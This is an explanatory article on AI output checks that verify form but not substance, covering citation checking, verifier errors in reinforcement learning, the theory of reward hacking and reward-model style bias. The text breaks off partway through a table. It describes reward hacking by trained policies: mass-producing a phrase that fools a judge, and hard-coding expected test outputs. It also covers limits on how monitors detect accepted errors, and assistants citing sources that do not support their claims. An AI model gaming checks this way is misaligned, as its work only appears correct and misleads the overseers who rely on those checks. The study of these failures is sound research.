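# Checks on AI systems that verify form but not substance

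## What it means to check form and to check substance

Developers test AI outputs at almost every stage, from choosing training data to supervising a finished product, and much of this testing is automatic. A check is any automatic or human test that passes, fails or scores an AI output. Examples include a program that tries to open a file, a second AI model that grades an essay and a filter that flags a dangerous request. Many checks test only the form of an output, such as whether it has a valid format, a working link or the expected words. An output can have all of these and still be false, irrelevant or unsafe. This matters most when developers train a model on a check's results, because the model then learns to produce whatever the check accepts.

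### One cited sentence, four checks

Deep research agents are AI systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, compared investment reports by such agents with reports by professional analysts. One AI-written report dates the end of a British competition case on Amazon to February 2024, and the sentence links to the official page on the case. The link is genuine, but the closing date on the page is 3 November. A reviewer could put four questions to this sentence, each harder to answer than the one before:

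1. Is a citation present? A short program can find the link in the text. The sentence passes.
2. Does the link open? A web request settles the matter, and the sentence passes again.
3. Is the page on the topic? A person or a language model has to read it. It is the page for this very case, so the sentence passes.
4. Does the page support the claim? The reader has to compare the dates, and the sentence fails.

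*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) implements a similar sequence of checks in software. A parser first pairs each sentence with its links, without using a language model. The link check gives a 1 if the page returns readable content and a 0 if the request fails. For the topic check, a language model reads the sentence beside up to 5,000 characters of the page and decides whether they concern the same subject. For the support check, a language model compares facts, numbers and dates, and a claim gets a 0 if the source contradicts it or does not mention it. Onweller and colleagues describe the three checks as increasingly difficult, and the AI reports they scored did much worse on the support check than on the link check.

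Even checking whether a citation is present takes some judgment. Models often put one link at the end of a passage, so Onweller and colleagues count it as the citation for all the uncited sentences before it. Other sentences need no source. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues first have a language model decide whether a sentence needs a citation, and discard the sentence if it doesn't. Under a prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a concrete factual claim, a number or a comparison needs a citation, but a transition or a summary of claims that already have sources does not.

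Real answers fail at each of the four points. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, draws on more than 3,000 AI answers to news questions, which evaluators from 22 public service media organisations examined. Microsoft's Copilot made several claims about Viktor Orbán without a source. Google's Gemini linked to articles by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that do not exist. Asked why Volodymyr Zelensky does not wear suits, Perplexity linked to an article about a Ukrainian band's Eurovision costumes. Perplexity also said the German news site Tagesschau had described Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the page it cited does not contain that description.

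A claim can pass all four checks and still be false. Copilot's answer to a question about bird flu described a vaccine trial as under way in Oxford, based on a BBC health page from 2006. A true claim can also fail the checks. Haque and colleagues found one whose cited link had never existed. *CompareDR* (2026) therefore includes a judge prompt that requires two verdicts on every claim: whether the original citation supports it, and whether all the available evidence does. The judge may not use extra sources to make up for a bad citation. For health information, *When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026) adds the question of whether the source is adequate for the reader's purpose, since a sound study of adults may be a poor guide to treating a child.

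### Two ends of a scale

A form check depends only on an output's structure, format, wording or the presence of parts, while a substance check depends on whether the output is true, does what was asked or has the property that matters. Most real checks fall somewhere in between. The topic check on the Amazon sentence requires some grasp of meaning, yet it would return the same verdict whether the sentence said February 2024 or 3 November. *DEEPRUBRIC* has a slightly stricter version, which counts a snippet as relevant if it supports some key points of the statement. The Amazon sentence would probably pass that too, since the page confirms that the case closed.

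Where a check falls between form and substance depends on its purpose. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) is about whether AI systems invent web addresses. For that question, checking whether a link works is a substance check, though an imperfect one, because a genuine link can also fail if the page is deleted or behind a paywall. In mathematics, comparing the final answer with an answer key is a substance check for someone who wants the right number, but closer to a form check for someone who wants valid reasoning, since a student or a model can reach the right number through flawed steps.

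Whether a check tests form or substance does not depend on the kind of tool that performs it. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a language model checks only form, because it is instructed to judge whether an output is well formed and to ignore whether it is correct. Conversely, a plain program can test substance. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of document editing, uses programs that check the finished file for, for instance, working formulas in a spreadsheet. A printed copy would look the same without the formulas, but they matter to a client who asked for a live spreadsheet.

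Checks on numbers have the same weakness as checks on links. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, traced the numbers in the papers back to the agents' files. Of 53 unsupported claims in the samples it describes, 47 used a value that existed in the files but belonged to another experiment, metric, run or statistic. In one recurring pattern, the papers reported a standard deviation as a mean. A program that only searched the files for each number would pass all 47 claims.

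### Where checks sit in making and running a model

Developers filter a model's training data, score its outputs during training and evaluate the trained model. Once the model is in use, they validate individual outputs before anyone relies on them and run monitors, which are classifiers or models that check inputs, outputs or internal states for harmful content or behaviour. At each of these points, developers can check form or substance.

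| Stage | Form check | Matching substance check |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The worked solution ends in a clearly marked answer | The marked answer is correct |
| Scoring outputs in training | The reply contains the required keyword | The reply has the content that the instruction called for |
| Evaluation | The investment report has all the required sections | Its earnings forecast matches the company's later results |
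| Validating outputs | The citation key matches an entry in the bibliography | The cited work supports the sentence |
| Monitoring in use | The message contains a word from a list of dangerous terms | The message seeks help in causing harm |

Several of these pairs come from working systems. Haque and colleagues graded investment reports partly on their coverage of required sections, and separately measured how far the forecasts were from the actual figures. In *ScientistOne* (2026), an AI system for research, a program first looks up each citation key, then a language model decides whether the abstract of the cited work supports the sentence. This second step can still miss a qualification that appears only in the body of the paper.

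### How a check becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to the same question. A verifier, which is a program or model that decides whether an output earns reward, scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the answer with an answer key or running software tests.

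Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a question, and the verifier accepts two, giving them a reward of 1 and the rest 0. GRPO, a common training method, compares each reward with the group's average, which is 0.25 here. The accepted answers are 0.75 above average and the rejected ones 0.25 below. After some rescaling, these differences determine how strongly training makes each answer more or less likely. If one of the accepted answers is wrong, training reinforces it as strongly as the right one. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

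Many tasks have no answer key. For these, developers can train a reward model to score outputs, usually on examples of which of two answers people preferred. They can also use a judge, a language model instructed to grade or compare outputs. A judge often works from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt that it marks as met or not met. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give five points for the advice to call an ambulance and one for plain wording. The judge may credit an answer for advice it doesn't contain, or the rubric may leave out important advice, which a better judge would not fix.

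Reward hacking occurs when measured reward rises but what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. The model need not intend this. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, the judge tended to approve answers that opened with a stock phrase of reasoning, and eventually about 94% of the policy's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". The policy could learn to trigger the judge's error because the error was systematic, meaning that it depended on a property of the output. Form checks are especially prone to such errors because they respond only to a visible property.

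The distinction between form and substance also applies to data filters. In another study in the survey, six models learned from worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained hacking, and two began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The remedy was to select examples by whether they achieved the real goal instead of by measured reward.

### False positives and false negatives

A check of correctness can accept a wrong output, which is a false positive, or reject a right one, which is a false negative. If an editor treats a working link as proof of support, the Amazon sentence is a false positive. A program that compares characters and rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2" produces a false negative.

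Making a check less likely to reject correct answers can make it more likely to accept wrong ones, and vice versa. *Veritas* (2026), a system in which language models write verifiers for agent tasks, has rules against both errors. A verifier must not reject a correct answer over wording, order or format, and it must not simply pass or fail everything. Where a task does not require an exact match, *Veritas* forbids tests of exact equality and prefers looser ones, such as checking whether the answer contains the expected value. That check accepts a correct answer with a few harmless extra words, but without further conditions it would also accept an answer that lists the right value among several wrong ones.

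A monitor's positive verdict is an alarm, so a false positive is a harmless item that it flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it misses. Letting something bad through is therefore a false negative for a monitor, though it is a false positive for a check of correctness. A keyword filter, for example, may flag a novelist's question about poison (a false positive) and miss a dangerous request that uses innocent words (a false negative).

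### Why developers use form checks

The plainest reason to check form instead of substance is that it takes less time. In preliminary work by Haque and colleagues, experts needed tens of hours to grade a single investment report, so the team turned to language models as judges. The best of three models agreed with the experts on 80% of comparisons between reports, and the worst on 31%. A program that counts sections or tests links finishes in moments and gives the same result each time on the same file.

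*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes a trade-off between code, which is easy to inspect and often highly accurate but narrow, and language models, which are flexible but inconsistent and too easily swayed by surface plausibility. To make code more widely useful, the paper searches for small sets of Python functions that together predict whether an output is correct. On a test of function calling, in which a model has to issue the right commands to other software, the best set raised the F1 score, which falls with both missed and mistaken detections, from 55.6 to 96.4. The same functions reached 74.3 on the outputs of a different model. The result is encouraging for code, but the drop suggests that some of the functions relied on patterns specific to the first model's outputs.

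Form checks work best when the requirement is formal. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) had checkers pick which of two responses better followed an instruction. When the worse response broke a rule on length, format or keywords, code picked correctly 60.6% of the time and a reasoning model 31.5%. When it broke a rule on style or content, code was right 13.2% of the time and the model 48.1%. Some of these figures are well below 50%, probably because ties counted as misses. Using code for the formal rules and the model for the others gave 58.1% overall, better than either alone. Language models count badly, which may explain their trouble with length. They can also be too strict about format. In a small hand audit for *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, every disagreement with the model that checked format arose because the model had flagged a response that didn't really break the instructions.

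A well-made program can come close to human judgement on a mixed task. The checkers in *DocOps* test file structure, search for key terms and compare the parts that an editor should have left alone. They agreed with a human auditor on 122 of 128 verdicts, with three false positives and three false negatives. This is a good result, but the outputs came from systems that had not trained against the checkers. Agreement could differ for a policy that received its reward from them.

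### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Gupta and Joshi observe that almost every published error rate for verifiers comes from a fixed set of outputs, while a policy in training keeps changing what it produces. Different kinds of study therefore provide different evidence. Theoretical results establish what must follow, under stated assumptions, when a check covers only part of a task, but not how often real checks meet those assumptions. Tests on matched pairs, in which two outputs differ only in form or only in substance, show which of the two a check responds to. They do not show whether a model would ever find any weakness they expose.

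Researchers come closest to showing cause and effect when they train a model against a check with a known fault and track both the measured reward and the real goal. These experiments cover a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a model from the Qwen family. Scoring form and content separately on the same outputs measures the gap between them. Audits of published work show how many errors reach readers despite the checks in place, but usually not which check missed them. To find out whether a better check would have helped, researchers need trials that compare outputs under the original check and a repaired one, using a measure independent of both.

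## What theory says about a check that sees only part of the task

The value of a pass depends on how often wrong outputs also pass. Suppose that 60% of a model's outputs are right, and that a check passes 99% of the right ones and 95% of the wrong ones. A test of whether a file opens could have rates like these, because most files with wrong contents open normally. Of 1,000 outputs, 594 of the 600 right ones pass, and so do 380 of the 400 wrong ones. Of the 974 outputs that pass, 594 are right, so a pass raises confidence in an output from 60% to 61%.

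A failure is more informative than a pass. Of the 26 outputs that fail, 20 are wrong, so a failed output has a 77% chance of being wrong, compared with 40% before the check. It can therefore make sense to discard the failures without treating a pass as evidence of quality. But the check catches only 20 of the 400 wrong outputs.

By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that an output is right by the ratio of the pass rate for right outputs to the pass rate for wrong ones. Here the odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. To raise confidence from 60% to 95%, a check that passes 99% of right outputs would have to pass no more than about 8% of wrong ones. Running the same check again would not help, because if its verdict depends only on form, the same 380 wrong outputs pass every time.

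### How reward can rise while correctness falls

In training, the mix of outputs does not stay at 60 to 40, because the policy changes in response to the verdicts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this process for a verifier that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. It divides the policy's responses into correct responses, accepted errors (which it calls hacks) and rejected responses. Acceptance, p, is the probability that the verifier accepts the policy's response. An accepted response earns 1 and a rejected one 0, so p is also the average reward. The share of accepted responses that are wrong is q, so the probability of a correct response is p × (1 − q).

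An invented example shows how reward and correctness can part ways:

| Quantity | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Accepted errors | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Rejected responses | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Acceptance and average reward, p | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Wrong share of accepted responses, q | 0.20 | 0.625 |

A developer who watches only the reward sees it rise from 0.50 to 0.80, while correctness falls from 0.40 to 0.30. If 80% of accepted responses had still been correct, the additional acceptances would have raised correctness by 0.24. But q, the share of accepted responses that are wrong, rose by 0.425. At the final acceptance rate of 0.80, that lowered correctness by 0.34, for a net loss of 0.10.

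Moya and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 makes the same comparison at each instant. Reward rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training if and only if, at some moment,

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

The left side is the correctness lost as the mix gets worse, and the right side is the correctness gained as acceptance rises. The inequality needs to hold only briefly, and correctness may recover afterwards. The share of errors can grow without correctness falling. If correct responses had risen from 0.40 to 0.50 and accepted errors from 0.10 to 0.30, q would have nearly doubled, to 0.375, but the policy would still have improved.

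q grows even though the verifier rewards correct responses and accepted errors equally. Proposition 3.2 attributes the growth to two drivers. One is *hack bias*, which can never reduce q. Each update makes accepted responses more likely, and accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common.

The other driver, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, arises because the same parameters produce all the responses. A change that favours correct responses over rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more. Suppose a verifier tests sorting programs on only three short lists, and most rejected programs print their results in the wrong layout. Training that favours the right layout makes correct programs more likely, but it may favour a program that only stores the three expected printouts even more, because that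 program contains little besides correctly laid-out text. Leakage can also be negative. If the policy learns to work through the sorting method step by step, correct programs may become more likely relative to the program that stores printouts, and q falls if this effect outweighs hack bias.

In symbols, let s<sub>G</sub>, s<sub>H</sub> and s<sub>N</sub> be the directions in which a small change of the parameters most increases the log-probability of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Then q grows exactly when

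(s<sub>H</sub> − s<sub>G</sub>) · (s<sub>G</sub> − s<sub>N</sub>) + q ‖s<sub>H</sub> − s<sub>G</sub>‖² > 0.

The dot product measures leakage, and the term with q measures hack bias.

The simplest case that Moya and colleagues work out has one prompt and three possible responses, each with its own parameter. In that case, q grows only if the accepted error is already more likely than the correct response. The invented policy starts with a probability of 0.10 for the accepted error and 0.40 for the correct response, so its decline could not happen there. Such a decline requires parameters that affect several responses at once, as they do in any neural network. The starting share still mattered in simulations by Moya and colleagues, where correctness rose throughout when q began at 0.1, rose and then fell when it began at 0.3, and fell throughout when it began at 0.5. A growing q strengthens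 hack bias, which can make q grow further, but the three directions also change during training, so the growth may stop.

### Why more records from the same check do not help

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer looking for the problem in the training records cannot be guaranteed success at any of three tasks, even if the records include every prompt, response, verdict, probability, gradient and parameter.

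A verifier that compares only the last two digits of an answer accepts both 1,742 and 9,942 from a policy that sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. If training starts from the same model with the same random choices in a world where 1,742 is right and in a world where 9,942 is right, the policy writes the same first response in both. The verifier then gives the same reward, so the update and the next response are also the same. The training records stay identical however long training runs, so they cannot be used to determine which answer is right.

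Proposition 4.1 applies this argument to *detection*, which means noticing that some accepted responses are wrong. Any set of records is consistent with every accepted response being correct, and also with some being wrong. A monitor that reads only the records raises an alarm equally often in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate.

Proposition 4.2 concerns *identification*, or telling which accepted responses are wrong. It applies even if the monitor knows that errors exist. Suppose that in one world some accepted responses are right and others are wrong. Swapping the two labels throughout gives a second world that also contains errors and produces the same records. Any guess about a particular response is right in one world and wrong in the other, so in at least one of them the monitor errs with probability at least one half.

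Proposition 4.3 is about *selective control*, which means making accepted errors less likely without making correct responses less likely. This does not in principle require identifying each error, but no method that uses only the records can guarantee it in both worlds. The labels are swapped between the two worlds, so an update that lowers the probability of errors in one lowers the probability of correct responses in the other.

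This applies to a common safeguard, the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started from. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the divergence between the policy and the reference model is at most 0.02, their probabilities of accepted errors can differ by at most 0.10. This bound is useful if the reference model rarely makes such errors. But the penalty limits only how far the policy moves, not whether it moves towards or away from correct responses.

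Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) used a similar pairing of opposite worlds in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In one example, a household robot receives the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, perhaps because the water has short-circuited its reward sensor. But if any kind of fault is possible, the shower reward could be genuine and the reward for baking cakes false. Behaviour that does well in one world does badly in the other, so any agent's worst-case shortfall from the best possible behaviour is at least half that of the worst agent. Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, since allowing every possible fault removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one.

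The same objection limits what Moya and colleagues' propositions show, because they rule out a guarantee that holds in every world compatible with the verdicts, including absurd ones. Anyone who can do the sum knows that 9,942 is wrong. A designer can use such knowledge to exclude worlds, for example by reading the program, working out what the task requires or labelling some accepted responses by hand. Each label excludes every world inconsistent with it, and Moya and colleagues use such labels to correct training. Vaguer knowledge may not be enough. Knowing that most accepted responses are right excludes a complete swap of the labels, but does not show which responses are wrong, or whether any are.

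Everitt and colleagues also obtain positive results once they restrict the possible faults. They assume that certain situations always give a true reward and that only a limited number of others are faulty. Even under these assumptions, an agent that tries to allow for the faults can still do almost as badly as possible. To avoid this, it needs information from outside its own reward signal, or some randomness in its choices to keep it from always pursuing the highest observed reward.

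Moya and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that the verifier and the set of prompts stay fixed, whereas developers may add tests during training. Their results about the growth of q assume exact, continuous updates, which real training only approximates. The argument about records doesn't depend on such updates, since it applies to any training procedure whose only information about correctness is the verdicts. That argument also holds if the verifier sometimes rejects correct responses, because this adds possible worlds without removing any. Such rejections do complicate the account of growth, because total correctness can fall even while accepted errors become rarer if the policy stops producing correct responses that the verifier rejects.

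### Random and systematic error

Other theoretical work reaches a more optimistic conclusion by assuming that a verifier's errors are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. For example, a verifier makes random errors if it accepts every wrong answer with the same one-in-five probability. A policy cannot learn which wrong answers such a verifier will accept, but it can learn to trigger a systematic error, as the policy that kept writing "Thought Process:" did.

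For random errors, a single number predicts the direction of training:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

A right answer receives an average reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer receives an average reward equal to the false-positive rate. J is the first average minus the second, so it is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a coin toss, and negative when wrong answers receive more reward than right ones. The check that passes 99% of right outputs and 95% of wrong ones has a J of 0.04.

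Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the consequences for GRPO. If b is the probability of a wrong answer to a question, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then in the simplest case

rate of change of b = −η × (J/σ) × b²(1 − b)².

Everything on the right side of the equation except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. Wrong answers eventually die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, there is no systematic change. Errors that leave J above zero slow training but don't change its outcome, according to Rad and colleagues.

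According to this formula, a policy that sometimes finds a right answer will eventually perform perfectly, even with a J of 0.04. In practice this may take a long time. When 97.4% of answers pass, all eight answers in a group pass about 81% of the time, and GRPO then has no difference in reward to learn from. If developers add a KL penalty, training instead settles at a point where some wrong answers remain. How many remain depends on J, so random errors then affect the final outcome.

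Verifiers with the same J can also differ in quality. Rad and colleagues randomly flipped rewards in a coding task to compare two versions with a J of 0.3. Training raised the model's success rate from 12.8% to 16.0% with only false negatives, and to 14.6% with only false positives. The σ in the formula may explain the difference. When most answers are wrong, false positives lead to many undeserved rewards. This increases σ, and because GRPO divides by σ, the useful signal shrinks.

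When a verifier's errors are systematic, J no longer reliably predicts the outcome. For example, a verifier might accept every right answer, but also any wrong answer that contains the word "Certainly". If 2% of the policy's wrong answers contain the word at first, J is 0.98 and the verifier looks almost perfect. Once the policy begins every answer with "Certainly", the false-positive rate is 100% and J is 0. Every answer then passes, so the reward gives the policy no signal to improve.

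Measuring J repeatedly during training would not solve the problem, because J is an average over all wrong answers. A wrong answer with the word gets the same reward as a right one, while a wrong answer without it gets none. In the invented example where the policy's correctness fell from 0.40 to 0.30, the verifier made no false negatives, but its false-positive rate rose from 17% (0.10/0.60) to 71% (0.50/0.70), so J fell from 0.83 to 0.29. The policy got worse even though J stayed positive, because a positive J implies improvement only if the verifier's errors are random.

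Egashira and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on how common the rewarded behaviour is at first and whether it usually accompanies right or wrong answers. In their training experiments, systematic false positives made some policies stall and others collapse. Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because a policy can learn to avoid whatever the verifier wrongly rejects.

Some systematic errors do little harm on average because the policy does not learn to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines real software tests that accept some wrong programs but have a positive J. As the theory of random errors predicts, accepted errors did not take over in any of the three families tested, although they declined in only one. However, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and those programs were concentrated on particular tasks,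 a problem the average does not show.

Gupta and Joshi say the largest gap in the field is the lack of a matching theory for errors that a policy can exploit under GRPO. Moya and colleagues fill part of this gap, since the accepted errors in their model can depend on any property of a response. But they analyse plain gradient ascent on the reward, without GRPO's comparison of responses within a group.

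### What a check can decide about a program

When an output is a program, a check can always reach a verdict on its structure, because the structure is finite and the check can read all of it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which a check can settle by counting. But Rice's theorem, proved in the 1950s, shows that no general procedure can decide whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

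*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates its claim with a gatekeeper who must allow only programs that never open a safe. One program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. It never opens the safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics, is true. Any other search could replace this one, so a gatekeeper who was always right could determine, for every search, whether it ever ends. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this.

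If a program does open the safe, running it for long enough will prove it, but no set of rules with checkable evidence can clear every program that never opens it. For some other requirements, such as that every request must eventually receive an answer, neither compliance nor violation can always be confirmed. Pérez-Acle stresses that the gatekeeper may read all the code and take unlimited time, so the obstacle is computational. The obstacle Moya and colleagues describe is missing information, which no amount of computation on the records can supply.

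Checks on behaviour can still be useful despite Rice's theorem and Pérez-Acle's results. A time limit makes every such rule decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until time is up, although for some programs a checker that is always right needs nearly the whole limit. Hard cases were also rare among 2.2 million random programs that Pérez-Acle simulated. This is less reassuring for a policy in training, because its programs are not random and may come to favour whatever the check misses. Rice's theorem does not apply to most written answers, and nothing in computability theory prevents a check from comparing the date in a sentence with the date on the cited page.

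A gatekeeper can also accept only programs whose structure guarantees the right behaviour. A program that contains no instruction that could open the safe, and cannot obtain one, will never open the safe. This form check does establish something about substance, but it also rejects programs that contain the instruction and would never reach it. McCann (2026), in *Governed Metaprogramming for Intelligent Systems*, describes a system built on this idea. Before an AI-written program may run, the system examines its parts, lists the powers it needs and the models it would call, estimates its cost, and compares all of these with a policy. McCann calls this the strongest decidable analysis available, but overlooks tests with a time limit. McCann also acknowledges that a program can satisfy every structural rule and still do something undesirable with the powers it has.

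## Reward models and judges tested on matched pairs of answers

A policy can exploit a check whose errors depend on some property of the output, so developers need to know which properties affect the verdict. If the check is a short program, they can read its code. But a reward model computes its score from billions of parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the score depends on an answer's accuracy or its length. Researchers therefore change one property of an answer, leave the others alone, and compare the scores of the two versions.

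Researchers can test a reward model on pairs of answers that differ only in style or only in correctness. If two answers have the same content but differ in length, formatting or tone, a good reward model should give them about the same score. If the style is the same but one answer contains a small but decisive error, that answer should score lower. Neither test is enough alone. For example, a model that gave every answer a score of 0.7 would pass the first test. Some researchers also give the wrong answer the more attractive style, to test whether style outweighs correctness in the model's scores.

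Without such matching, style can reveal which answer is preferred. The first RewardBench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, consists of prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected answer. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), the preferred answer to the benchmark's maths problems often has the final result in a box, while the rejected one has it after the words "# Answer". A program could do well on those problems by looking for the box, without doing any mathematics.

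### How RM-Bench works

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. In one example, the correct answer is that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer is identical except that "entanglement" replaces "superposition". One reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong answer 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer that ended with a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

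Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write most of the right and wrong answers, to keep a reward model from scoring well just by recognising the better writer. For general knowledge, GPT-4o added factual errors to its own answers, and human annotators confirmed the errors. For maths and code, the researchers collected several attempts at each problem, checked them against an answer key or software tests, and kept one that passed and one that failed. In the safety part, the right response refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one that sounds alarming.

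Each answer then exists in three styles: detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type), the same detailed text without formatting, and a concise summary. For general knowledge, the right answers average 423, 351 and 40 tokens respectively, a token being a word or part of a word. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three splits:

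| | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer: concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right answer: detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right answer: detailed, formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The right answer has the richer style on the easy split, and the wrong answer has it on the hard split. A reward model that always chose the richer style would score 100% on the easy split, 0% on the hard split and about 50% on the normal split, where it would have to guess. It would average about 50%, the same as if it guessed on every split. A reward model that responded only to substance would score about the same on all three, so the gap between the easy and hard scores shows how strongly style affects the model's score.

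A summary may leave out steps or explanations that a reader would want, so a higher score for the detailed version may reflect content as well as style. This explanation is weaker on the hard split, where the detailed answer is wrong.

In 2024, the reward model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on the easy split and 46.6% on the hard one. Its hard scores in maths and code were 28.4% and 30.7%, so in those subjects it usually chose the wrong answer if that answer looked better. Of the 20 models with the highest averages, 13 scored below 50% on the hard split, and even a model from Nvidia with 340 billion parameters reached only 56.1%. One model tended to favour plainer answers, which is no better as a guide to accuracy. It scored 57.5% on the easy split and 69.4% on the hard one.

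### How recent reward models score

Some reward models have since almost closed the gap. The best regular model in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* series (2025) scores 86.5% on the hard split, and an experimental version scores 93.5%. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) still described the series as state of the art in robustness to length and formatting bias. But Wang, Donoway and Murfet's own reward model scored 42.4% before they tried to reduce its bias. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) reports hard-split scores between 21% and 44% for a new reward model design.

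| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| The same, experimental version (2025) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, by Wang and colleagues (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
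| Qwen3-8B, by Miao and colleagues (2026) | 93.5 | 76.8 | 43.0 |

Much of the bias probably comes from the training data. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that people prefer the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs across open datasets, and that reward models amplify this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward. The three regular Skywork-Reward-V2 models in the table all learned from the same 26 million pairs, which were selected with the help of human annotators and language models. Yet their hard scores range from 54.8% to 86.5%, so the underlying language model must matter as well.

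An average over the splits can hide a growing bias. When Miao and colleagues applied their design to Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, the overall score rose from 58.0% to 59.8%, but the score on the hard split fell from 34.7% to 21.1%. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have adopted a reward model that was easier to mislead with style.

Reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict still have this problem to some extent. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one to list the differences between two answers and separate the important ones from those of style. It averaged 76.1% on RM-Bench, higher than the other reasoning models in their comparison but well below the best Skywork models.

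*RewardBench 2* (2025) is a broader test than the first RewardBench, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average. For most prompts, a reward model has to score one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would succeed about a quarter of the time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 84.1% for its best regular model and 86.5% for the experimental version. Among general-purpose models from 2025 that have since had successors, it lists Claude Opus 4 at 76.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 77.2%.

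Reward models are particularly weak at judging whether an answer follows precise instructions. *BiArbiter*, a small reward model from November 2026, scores 95.6% in the category that tests whether an answer stays on topic but 44.4% in the category for precise instructions, where the experimental Skywork model scores 67.8%. Many precise instructions are formal rules, and Peng, Qi and colleagues found that code checks such rules better than a reasoning model does.

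A good score on RewardBench 2 does not show that a reward model resists being swayed by style, because the benchmark does not match its answers for style. The model by Wang and colleagues that got 42.4% on the hard split of RM-Bench scored 77.4% on RewardBench 2, slightly above Claude Opus 4. Overlap between training and test data can also inflate a score. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that the makers of an earlier Skywork model removed 4,957 training pairs because they overlapped with prompts in the first RewardBench. RM-Bench takes its prompts from public collections, so overlap is a risk there too.

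Developers also write rewards specifically for factual accuracy, but form can affect these scores too. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) took answers from several training methods and scored all of them with every method's reward. The scores conflicted with one another and with the benchmarks, though they should have largely agreed if all the rewards measured factuality. One reward gave higher scores to short answers. Another gave its own method's answers the highest scores only because all the other answers failed its format check.

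### Sound and hacked answers of equal length

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs, each with a sound answer and a "hacked" one containing a hidden flaw. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and sound answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to add one type of flaw while preserving its length and structure. Law students then reviewed the pairs. The two answers differ in length by 1% on average, so a preference for long answers cannot explain the results. The remaining pairs come from an older collection of general questions.

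Eight open reward models gave the sound answer the higher score in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs. Guessing would give 50%. Five of the eight fell below that on at least one type of flaw, and results varied widely between flaws:

| Flaw in the hacked answer | Lowest of eight models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
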